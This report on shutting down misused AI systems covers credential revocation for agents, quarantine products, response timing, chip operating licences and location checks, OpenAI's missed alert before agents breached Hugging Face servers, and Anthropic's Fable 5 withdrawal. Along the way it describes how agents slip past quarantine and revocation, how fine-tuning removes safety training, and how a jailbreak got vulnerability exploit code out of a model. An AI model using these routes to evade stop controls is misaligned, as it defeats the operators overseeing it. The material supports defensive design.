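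| Revoke credentials | Everything that uses those keys | Other programs with the same key | The owner installs new keys |
| Suspend the account | All use through that account | Colleagues, and customers of any product built on it | The user appeals, or the provider corrects its mistake |
| Withdraw a model version | All use of that version | Every customer who relies on it | The provider restores it |
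| Stop servers | Everything on those machines | Users of any other model running there | Staff restart the machines and reload the models |

Anthropic uses the two mildest responses on its public Fable models, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. It blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning and passes most other flagged requests to a less capable model, currently Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for hacking techniques. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and may return to it if the flagged request is still in the conversation.

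Even these responses affect honest users. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including web pages and files, so a document written by someone else can trigger a block. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" once triggered the switch. This is a small annoyance in a chat window, but software that uses the API gets no substitute answer unless its developer has set one up, so the same flag can interrupt a customer's product.

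Slowing an account gives the provider time to investigate. An attack that needs 3,000 requests takes 50 minutes at 60 requests a minute, but more than eight hours at six a minute. Slowing the account doesn't stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

Operators can take further steps when the system is an agent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, suggests reducing a suspicious agent's freedom before shutting it down. The operator can make it simulate its actions instead of carrying them out, or require a person to approve each one. This also preserves the session for investigators, who might lose it if the operator killed the program immediately.

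Account penalties also vary in severity. Kimi's *Account suspension & appeals* lists blocking content, freezing an account, withdrawing some or all paid benefits, and ending service.

Withdrawing a whole model version is hard to justify when only one customer is causing the problem, because it cuts off every other customer. It makes more sense when the fault is in the model, or when anyone could use a newly discovered jailbreak. Restoring a model can take much longer than withdrawing it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 two weeks after the US government imposed export controls on the model.

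### Why there is no single plug

A large model usually doesn't fit on one chip, so a provider splits its weights across several chips that work together as one copy. The provider runs many copies, often in several data centres. A program called a load balancer sends each request to a copy with spare capacity. If a machine fails, the load balancer sends requests to other copies, so the service keeps running. The same would happen if someone unplugged a machine to stop the model.

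Blocking requests to a model is usually quicker than shutting down the machines that run it. The provider can set its gateways, the servers that receive requests, to reject any request for that model. The machines keep running, and staff must still end the answers and agent runs already in progress, because a gateway that checks only new requests will let those finish.

A commercial model may also be available in several places, such as the developer's own apps, its API and cloud platforms, so a change by the developer may not take effect everywhere at once. When Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on 6 August 2026, the change reached its own apps and API first, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft's platforms were due to follow. This delay doesn't show how fast Anthropic could withdraw a model, because a classifier update is less urgent than a shutdown.

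Even within one company, it can be hard to find all the work that needs to be stopped. OpenAI is building a tool that will let staff halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, type of agent or task. Without such a tool, responders have to find each run before they can end it.

### Stopping an agent by revoking its credentials

An agent works in a loop. A program gives the model a task, and the model outputs an action to take, such as sending an email. The program carries out the action using a credential, often a token, which is a string of characters that the email service accepts as proof of permission. The program then sends the result to the model, which outputs the next action.

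A provider can break this loop by refusing to answer the agent's requests. The agent then gets no new decisions from that model, but its program may still have actions waiting, or may switch to another company's model. Revoking the token makes the email service refuse the action, whichever model chose it. This is most useful to the business that runs the agent or the service the agent uses, since a model provider often doesn't control the tokens for its customers' tools.

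How quickly revocation works depends on how the service checks tokens. Some tokens contain everything needed to validate them, so a service can accept one without contacting another system and may never be notified that the issuer has cancelled it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes two remedies. The service can check every token with a central server, which delays every action, or the issuer can make tokens last about five minutes, so that a revoked agent fails at its next renewal.

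Tokens can also expire after a set number of actions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, recommends this because an agent can take many actions before a time limit runs out. For example, an agent that acts once a second can take 900 actions on a token with 15 minutes left, but a 200-action limit would stop it from using the token after 200.

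Administrators can easily think they have stopped an agent when they haven't. Okta, which manages logins for businesses, describes its kill switch as a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues its tokens. The agent then cannot get new tokens, but the ones it already has work until they expire, unless someone also revokes them.

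Agents complicate shutdown further by starting sub-agents that have their own credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a "legal kill switch" in which revoking an agent's authority also invalidates every credential derived from it. That is the right rule, but it works only if every service that accepts those credentials receives notice of the revocation.

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which some services didn't receive a revocation order. The researchers set up eight gateways that controlled access to files and databases, and two relays that each passed revocation orders to four of the gateways. Both relays acknowledged and stored the order, but the researchers had cut one off from its gateways. Of 225 test actions attempted afterwards, 112 went through, and the result was the same in every round.

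The researchers chose how many gateways to cut off, so the result doesn't measure how often real revocations fail. It does show that an acknowledgement is poor evidence that an agent has stopped. In a second test with a live agent, when the revocation order reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later attempts. When it didn't, the agent made 344 more calls, which led to 145 changes to files or databases.

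Work already handed to another service is even harder to stop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent places a job in a queue and reserves something with an outside provider. The operator then successfully cancels the task and revokes the agent's token, and the agent's program exits, but a remote worker can still pick up the job and complete the reservation.

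Their remedy includes a "fence" at the service that would carry out the action. The fence rejects any request that depends on the cancelled permission, however long ago the agent made it. In small tests without outside providers, a scheduled action still went through when the operator only cancelled the task or only retired the permission, but it was blocked when the service also had a fence. The design also lets a worker continue any jobs it has separate permission to do, so stopping one customer's agent doesn't stop another customer's work.

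The stop controls in common agent software are also unreliable. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks and found that none fully prevented further actions after a pause, a cancellation or a timeout. An operator therefore needs to confirm a stop at the services the agent was using, because the program running the agent may report success too early.

Operators can stop an agent without deleting it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording each agent as registered, active, suspended or retired. A suspended agent loses its permissions, but investigators can still see who owned it and what it did.

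### MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that connects business software, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. In announcing it, MuleSoft claimed that an operator could halt one request, one session, one agent or a customer's entire account, and could either let current work finish or cut it off at once. The company also said the product revokes the agent's tokens instantly and that the order to halt holds "even if the agent tries to evade it".

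MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a narrower process for agents that reach their models through relays called model proxies. One policy flags an agent when it detects suspicious behaviour at a proxy, such as leaks of personal data. A person reviews the flag and can quarantine the agent, after which a second policy blocks that agent's identity at the proxy.

Administrators have to apply the blocking policy to each proxy separately. According to the instructions, quarantine covers only the proxies that have the policy, although MuleSoft has also claimed that it blocks traffic across every proxy at once. If a company protects nine of its ten proxies, a quarantined agent with access to the tenth may be able to keep working. Quarantine also requires gateways that the customer manages.

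The block also depends on recognising the agent. Both policies must read the agent's identity from the same token field, and the blocking policy looks for an exact match. An agent could get around the block if it obtained a second identity, or a key that let it reach a model without using the proxy. The instructions do not describe revoking tokens or halting a single session. MuleSoft announced the product before its general release, so those features may come later, but a buyer should ask for a demonstration of them.

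MuleSoft also advertises that every intervention is reversible and that a false alarm disrupts work for a few seconds. That is plausible for the block itself, since an operator can restore access with a couple of clicks. But restoring access doesn't recall an email the agent sent before the block, or serve a customer who gave up waiting during it.

### How long a stop takes

Revocation is only one of several delays between the start of misuse and its end. The figures below are illustrative, not measured. They assume an agent that acts once a second and services that accept its credentials until they expire.

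| Stage | A person decides; credentials last 15 minutes | Automatic pause; credentials last one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the misuse | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Deciding to stop | 30 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Sending the order to the servers that issue credentials | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Waiting for the last credential to expire | 15 minutes | 1 minute |
| Total | 52 minutes | 8 minutes |
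| Actions taken | 3,120 | 480 |

Automating the decision prevents 1,800 actions, and shorter-lived credentials prevent 840. Delivering the shutdown order twice as fast would prevent only 60, so a company with slow decisions gains little from buying a faster kill switch. The number of actions is only a rough measure of harm, because an agent could delete a database with its first action.

Shorter credential lifetimes put more load on the server that handles renewals. A thousand agents make 96,000 renewals a day if they renew every 15 minutes, and 1.44 million if they renew every minute. If the server fails, legitimate agents with one-minute credentials also stop within a minute.

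Automatic pauses interrupt more legitimate runs than pauses that staff must approve first. Suppose a company gets 100 alerts a month and 95 are false. If staff review each alert before acting, they can let most of the legitimate runs continue. An automatic pause interrupts all 95, and if each waits half an hour for a review, the company loses about 48 hours of agents' work a month.

Companies disagree about whether a person should make the decision to stop an agent. MuleSoft argues that a person should, while OpenAI eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes an automatic switch for a simpler problem, in which an agent keeps starting on the same records and running up charges. The system sends alerts and can disable whatever is starting the agent once the repetition passes a threshold.

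Software can easily measure repetition, and wrongly stopping a repeated task rarely does much harm. Judging whether a security tester has permission to attack a server is much harder for software. A sensible compromise is to automate small, reversible steps, such as pausing one agent's actions for a few minutes, and let a person decide whether to suspend an account or withdraw a model.

### OpenAI's missed alert and its 30-minute rule

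OpenAI's July 2026 incident shows that a decision can take far longer than half an hour. On 27 June, a security tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and it continued.

OpenAI paused its cybersecurity evaluations after an outage in early July and resumed them on 7 July. Agents gained control of Hugging Face servers on 11 July, two weeks after the alert. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began stopping the active runs on 19 July, 22 days after the alert. A faster way to end a run would not have helped in June, because staff had chosen not to end the run.

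Under the later rule, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors find concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes of the page that the alarm is false. If both periods ran in full, an agent acting once a second could take 3,600 actions before the pause. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

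Staff who are unsure about an alert must now stop the run, whereas in June they could let it continue. The rule might still not have stopped the June run, because it covers only the most severe alerts and depends on what staff count as a false alarm. The June alert was accurate, so tracing the activity to an approved evaluation should not have been enough to dismiss it.

OpenAI is also specifying who may pause or end a run, isolate a system and approve a restart. Without clear authority, an on-call engineer may hesitate to interrupt another team's expensive experiment. Separating the power to restart from the power to stop would also help, since the team that wants its results has a reason to restart too soon.

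### What to drill and measure

A company can test its kill switch with a harmless agent that writes the time to a file once a second. Someone starts the agent without warning the on-call staff and triggers an alert. The last entry in the file shows when the agent stopped, even if the control panel reported a different time. If the agent also starts two sub-agents and puts a job in a queue, the drill tests whether the shutdown also stops them.

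The company should repeat the drill under worse conditions. It could cut one gateway off from revocation orders, as Liu and colleagues did, or run the drill at night with the first person paged not answering. It should also practise withdrawing a model from every cloud platform that offers it, using a test model so that customers don't lose service.

*SoK* uses time-to-contain as its main measure of response speed. A single total can hide which stage caused a delay, so it helps to time each one. *AIR* (2026), which describes a system for handling incidents caused by agents, separately measures how long the system takes to recognise an incident, to contain it and repair the damage, and to write a rule to prevent it from happening again. A company with human responders should also time the decision, which was the slow part at OpenAI.

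Averages can also be misleading. If seven gateways block an agent after two minutes and the eighth takes 15, the average is under four minutes, but the agent could act through the eighth for the full 15. The slowest gateway's time is therefore the one to report.

Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only when every listed gateway has confirmed the block and separate checks of the files and databases show that no forbidden action got through during a set period. Zhu and Wang add that missing evidence should produce a verdict of "indeterminate", never success. A gateway that doesn't reply may have blocked the agent or may not have received the order.

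Drills should also cover recovery, so that staff know how long it takes to restore an agent stopped by mistake and whether it then repeats work it had already done. The share of mistaken stops is also worth tracking, because staff who have seen too many may start ignoring alerts.

### Appeals by wrongly suspended users

Someone who loses an account still needs a way to reach the provider. Anthropic lets banned users log in to fill out an appeal form. Individual customers banned for breaking its usage policy can still export their data, so they needn't lose their past work if the ban was a mistake. OpenAI sends an appeal link with its deactivation notice and has a separate form for people who can't find the email. That form asks for the user and organisation IDs and any relevant context, so it helps to keep a record of them outside the account.

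Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, so about 3% of appeals succeeded.

Appeals work less well when the provider makes the same mistake many times. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI wrongly deactivated some accounts because of what its support staff called a "known issue". In the forum thread *Account Deactivated*, a user banned on 5 June reported that their appeal had been rejected automatically. Support staff said the issue had been resolved and told users who were still locked out to open a ticket, which this user had already done.

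A reply in another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, mentions a mass suspension on 5 July, so there may have been two events, or one of the dates may be wrong. The reply suggests that some users' appeals were processed before the wider fix, and that anyone still suspended probably needed an individual review. A provider that discovers such a fault should reopen every affected case itself, including appeals it has already rejected, because it has records of which accounts it suspended and when, while each user knows only that their own appeal failed.

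## Locks built into model weights and chips

When a model runs on someone else's machine, the developer cannot withdraw it as they could a hosted model, so any kill switch has to be in the weights, the surrounding software or the chips. Whoever controls the machine can study the switch in private for as long as they like. The switch's security therefore depends on how accurately its designer judged that person's abilities, such as whether they can edit a program, retrain a model or extract a secret from a chip.

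### Licence checks in software

The simplest lock is a licence check like those in commercial software. The developer supplies the weights with a program that runs them. At startup, the program contacts a licence server or reads a signed licence file, and loads the model only if the licence is valid. The developer revokes access by not renewing the licence.

A licence check in the software works only if the user runs the program unchanged. A user can delete the check or load the weights into a different program, which will give the same answers if it does the same arithmetic. Disguising the check makes it slower to remove, but one person who removes it can share the result with everyone else. Such a check needs no elaborate testing, because anyone with ordinary programming skills can be expected to defeat it eventually. It still helps honest companies that might not otherwise notice their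 licence had lapsed.

### Encrypted weights

The developer can instead distribute the weights in encrypted form and release the key only after remote attestation. This requires a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. In a typical design:

1. The protected area loads the developer's software and creates a pair of keys, one public and one private.
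2. The processor signs a statement identifying the software and the public key.
3. The developer's server checks the signature and confirms that the software is an approved version.
4. The server encrypts the key to the weights so that only the protected area can read it, and sends it.

If the user edits the software to remove a restriction, the signed statement changes and the server withholds the key. The developer can also require the software to renew its permission every few hours, which lets the developer stop a model that is already running.

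In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the security company Mithril Security built a demonstration of this idea using the security module of an Intel processor, according to a Wired article excerpted by Fist (2024). The demonstration is good evidence that the scheme can work when the owner cooperates, but much weaker evidence that it can work when the owner attacks the hardware.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, warned that commercial versions of these technologies typically do not defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) still described the security challenges for AI chips as severe and unsolved. An attacker needs to succeed only once, because a decrypted copy of the weights will run on any suitable machine without anyone's permission.

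### Behaviour that needs a secret key

A developer can also train the lock into the model. In some training examples, the prompt contains a long secret phrase and the model answers difficult questions fully. In the others, the phrase is missing and the model refuses or answers badly. The developer can then publish the weights and give the phrase only to verified users.

A long random phrase is hard to guess, but someone who has downloaded the weights doesn't need it. The phrase unlocks an ability the model already has, so further training can teach the model to use that ability without the phrase. The lock therefore depends on users being unable to retrain the model, which is more likely when they use a hosted model than when they have their own copy.

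A phrase-based lock is also a poor kill switch because every copy of the model responds to the same phrase. If one user leaks it, the developer cannot cancel it in the copies people already have. Retraining is the obvious way around the phrase, so the most relevant test results are those for retraining in general.

### Training that is hard to undo

Developers commonly train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests. This training mostly changes when a model uses its knowledge and leaves much of the knowledge in place. Retraining adjusts the same weights, so it can weaken the refusals without teaching the model anything new about weapons or hacking.

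Removing a model's safety training can also be very cheap. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one GPU (a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most AI models). The altered model answered the vast majority of harmful requests.

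Researchers have tried to make safeguards more durable by simulating this kind of attack during training and adjusting the weights so that the attack achieves less. But the developer has to choose which attacks to simulate, and the user can try other data, other settings or more training.

Results are hard to compare because each team picks its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) applies a common set of tests to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. The tests cover nine kinds of tampering, from deliberate attacks to harmless customisation, which can also weaken a model's safeguards. Simple attacks can defeat defences against fine-tuning, according to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026).

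A more promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing knowledge instead of uncovering knowledge it already has. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained this way seemed to resist a larger amount of hostile retraining on biology than earlier studies had tried.

The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is rough, because the studies used different models, data and settings. They also compared how much retraining each study carried out, not how much was needed to break each defence. The result supports filtering, but it doesn't establish how much better it is than the alternatives.

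Filtering depends on the user not having the missing material. Someone with a collection of specialist papers could retrain the model on them or put them in the prompt. Filtering is also a bad fit for skills such as finding software flaws, which defenders need too.

Neither durable refusals nor filtering gives the developer a way to switch a model off later.

### Operating licences for chips

Chips are harder to alter than model weights. The owner can copy and edit weights at no cost, but changing a circuit usually takes special equipment and has to be done one chip at a time.

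CNAS proposed putting a security module on every high-performance AI chip made for data centres. The module would check that the chip had genuine, current firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. It could also check for an up-to-date licence specific to that chip, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working.

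Sastry and colleagues described a similar arrangement, in which a small processor on the chip holds a signed digital certificate. A regulator would decide on renewals, and the manufacturer could administer them. A chip with an expired certificate would stop or slow down. Sastry and colleagues called this kind of enforcement "highly speculative" and said it might be justified only if the expected harm from AI was extremely high.

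Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version that existing chips might be able to run after a firmware update. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key in its firmware. The process then has five steps:

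1. When the chip starts, it confirms that the manufacturer signed its firmware and looks for a stored licence.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, the name of the chip, and whether the serial number is higher than on any licence it has used before.
3. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a counter.
4. The counter falls as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.
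5. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

The serial number stops an owner from using the same licence twice, and naming the chip stops them from copying one licence to thousands of chips. Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in just under eight days.

The chip doesn't have to be online. An owner could email the regulator a list of chips and load the licences by hand, so Petrie calls the scheme offline licensing.

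A regulator revokes a licence by declining to issue the next one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a direct order to stop. The owner gains nothing by blocking a renewal, because the current licence then expires.

### How long a licence should last

The main drawback of this method is delay. Suppose 10,000 chips hold 30-day licences and a regulator revokes all of them at a random moment in the cycle. The average chip has 15 days left, so the owner still has 150,000 chip-days of use. Shorter licences reduce the delay but make a licence server failure more damaging.

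The table compares three licence lengths. It assumes that the chips run continuously, their expiry times are evenly spread, and each chip renews only when its licence runs out. The last two columns show the effect of a two-day server failure on an owner who has done nothing wrong.

| Licence length | Use left after revocation | Chips stopped by the end of the failure | Use lost during the failure |
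|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 150,000 chip-days | 667 | 667 chip-days |
| 7 days | 35,000 chip-days | 2,857 | 2,857 chip-days |
| 1 day | 5,000 chip-days | 10,000 | 15,000 chip-days |

The remaining use can be substantial. At the speed and efficiency Sastry and colleagues assume for Nvidia's H100, 150,000 chip-days would provide about a fifth of the computing they cite for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. With one-day licences, the figure would be less than 1%. A cyberattack using an already trained model needs far less computing than training does, so even a one-day licence could leave plenty of time for it.

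Renewing licences early protects against failures. If each chip replaces its 30-day licence after 15 days, it always has at least 15 days left, so a two-day failure doesn't stop any chips. But when the regulator revokes the licences, the average chip has 22.5 days left, which raises the remaining use to 225,000 chip-days.

Owners could also stockpile licences. Petrie's licences are limited by running time and have no expiry date, so unused ones stay valid. If every owner in the example had saved three spare licences for each chip, they would have another 900,000 chip-days. Petrie proposes that, before issuing more licences for a chip, the regulator require proof through remote attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

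The chip's hardware may also limit the use of very short licences. Petrie suggests recording used licences in the chip's fuses, each of which can be set only once, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 spare fuses and each licence used one, the fuses would last about eight years with 30-day licences but just over three months with one-day licences. The chip could instead send the regulator a fresh random number to sign each time it needed permission. This would avoid using up fuses but require the regulator to answer quickly.

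### How well a chip licence would hold

Public documentation suggests that the H100 already has the most important features Petrie's design needs. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version would take six months.

Firmware alone would not prevent physical attacks on the chip, such as tampering with the wires that carry its clock signal. Petrie argues that these attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Those obstacles are a reasonable defence against a smuggler or a small company, but a government could afford the equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes firmware licences on current chips as very unlikely to be secure against a government. It suggests adding security cameras or other ways to reveal tampering, which would require access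 to the building where the chips are kept.

An attacker could also steal the regulator's private key and sign their own licences. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, so that one stolen key is not enough.

Later designs put more of the lock in the hardware. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each would check for a current authorisation and disable essential functions without one, so defeating a single block would not unlock the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

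Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything going into and out of the AI chip. Ansari thinks this would be easier to protect physically but would create a single point of failure. It could also slow the chip down, and nobody has published an estimate of how much.

Ansari argues that regulators should aim for chips that reveal tampering, because nobody can make a tamper-proof chip. That standard is sensible if inspectors can visit the data centre, but it does little about smuggled chips, because inspectors don't know where to look for them.

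Chip licences might stop a large unauthorised training run, but they are also poorly suited to preventing most of the misuse providers have reported. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but running a finished one takes far fewer, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that rules on computing power could not reliably reach someone running a few copies of a small model. CNAS would apply its mechanisms mainly to data-centre chips, so a fraudster running an open-weight model on a gaming computer would not need a licence.

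### Checking where a chip is

A location check is less drastic than a licence. It can show that a chip has not left an approved region, without being able to turn the chip off.

The most developed method of checking a chip's location measures delay. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a private key and sends back. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen would take at least 60 milliseconds to answer a server in Frankfurt, about 9,000 kilometres away.

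The owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply can prove that the chip is close to a server. A slow reply might only mean that the network is congested.

Someone could cheat by extracting the private key and putting it in an ordinary computer near the server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is unclear whether current chips are secure against this. Methods using GPS or signals from mobile phone masts both need an antenna on the chip, and the paper estimates they would take two to four years.

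Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100s, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund also says working prototypes exist. Both support legislation to require location checks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly uses something similar for its own AI chips. Its task is easier because it controls both the chips and the buildings and has no reason to fake the chips' locations.

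Industry groups respond that nobody has validated the technology at global scale. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because nobody can test a global system before deploying one. A prototype is good evidence that the method works, but not of how many false alarms to expect. If one in a thousand compliant chips failed its check, a million exported chips would produce 1,000 false alarms in each round of checks. A gradual rollout would let regulators measure that rate before they had to rely on the system.

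A chip in an approved data centre passes a location check even if a company in China is renting it over the internet, because the check doesn't identify who is using the chip. The remote-access rule that BIS introduced in November covers that gap, so the two measures work better together.

### US chip security bills

Congress is close to requiring checks of this kind. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill includes the Chip Security Act, and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. The bill also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales to China of AI chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell models for at least 18 months.

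*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) contains a June version of the Chip Security Act. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips for data centres have a "chip security mechanism", which must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism need not involve the chip itself. The department could accept on-site audits, regular statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or a delay-based check using software or firmware.

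The June text does not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing (which disables a chip outside a permitted area) or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It also does not cover chips in the United States. If the final law keeps this wording, it will help officials find smuggled chips but will not itself require a way to switch them off.

It could still lead to stronger controls. The department would have to study possible improvements within two years, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and could then require those it judged appropriate.

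Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to track exported chips and prevent those without a proper licence from starting up. He now intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, which is close to what CNAS proposed in 2024.

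### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia designs most of the chips in question. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., set out the company's position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that its chips do not have kill switches and should not have them.

Reber mainly argues that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. His example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt messages strongly while still letting officials read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access reduced trust in it.

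He also rejects comparing a hardware switch to tools for finding or wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use those. The switch would be permanent and outside the owner's control, like a remote for a car's parking brake that the dealer keeps after the sale.

The concern about a single point of failure is a good one, because anyone who could misuse a licensing system could stop a very large number of chips at once. Sastry and colleagues raise the same concern. Reber's examples of medical scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles are less convincing, because CNAS would limit its mechanisms mainly to data-centre chips and would tell owners about them. Unlike the Clipper Chip, which gave officials access to private messages, an operating licence only needs to control whether a chip may run.

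His objections also have little force against a location check that cannot disable anything. Nvidia's representatives privately told Foster that the company could implement the Chip Security Act's tracking measures, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the same measures "potentially infeasible". Foster said the representatives never put this private statement in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But the Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop".

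Nvidia offers an optional tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Petrie notes that Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips in 2021, and thinks a licence would probably be simpler to build than that limit because it wouldn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another. Nvidia's objection is therefore mainly about whether anyone should have this power over a chip. The company also has a commercial interest in selling chips with fewer restrictions.

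### What exists today

Many of the parts for these locks are already in use. CNAS notes that iPhones use on-chip security to block unauthorised apps, and that Google uses it to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Some commercial hardware needs a licence to operate. But these products mostly protect owners who want the protection, and a regulator's licence would have to work even if the owner wanted to remove it.

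| Status | Locks in weights | Locks in chips |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Software licence checks; training to refuse | Firmware checks at start-up; optional monitoring by the owner |
| Prototype | Weights unlocked by attestation; secret-key behaviour; tamper-resistant training; filtered training data | Delay-based location checks on H100s |
| On paper only | | Operating licences issued by a regulator for AI chips; thousands of embedded off-switches; guarantee processors |

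CNAS estimated that leading chip companies could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. Ansari cites a further four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If the companies began in January 2027, secure licences would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Older chips would still be running without these licences, and according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors might have to find them by less technical means, such as satellite images.

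## The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for every customer, three days after releasing them. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using them, and the company could not tell which of its users were foreign. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never used export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad, to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

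| Date | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | Selected partners in Project Glasswing |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | The department allows a partial return | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls | No customers | Approved US organisations |
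| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

### From a warning to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards while testing the model, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

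The next day, officials asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes and no earlier warning of a national security concern, but White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to work with them. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the administration, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused both options, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

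The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to get the government's approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. This worked well as a kill switch for a hosted model, since both models were offline by 10 pm that evening while the older Claude models kept running.

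### What the Amazon researchers found

The researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Forrester's *Total Recall* relays security expert Katie Moussouris's explanation that the safeguards blocked a request to review code for security problems but allowed a request to fix the same code. Even then, the process took several steps and some manual work.

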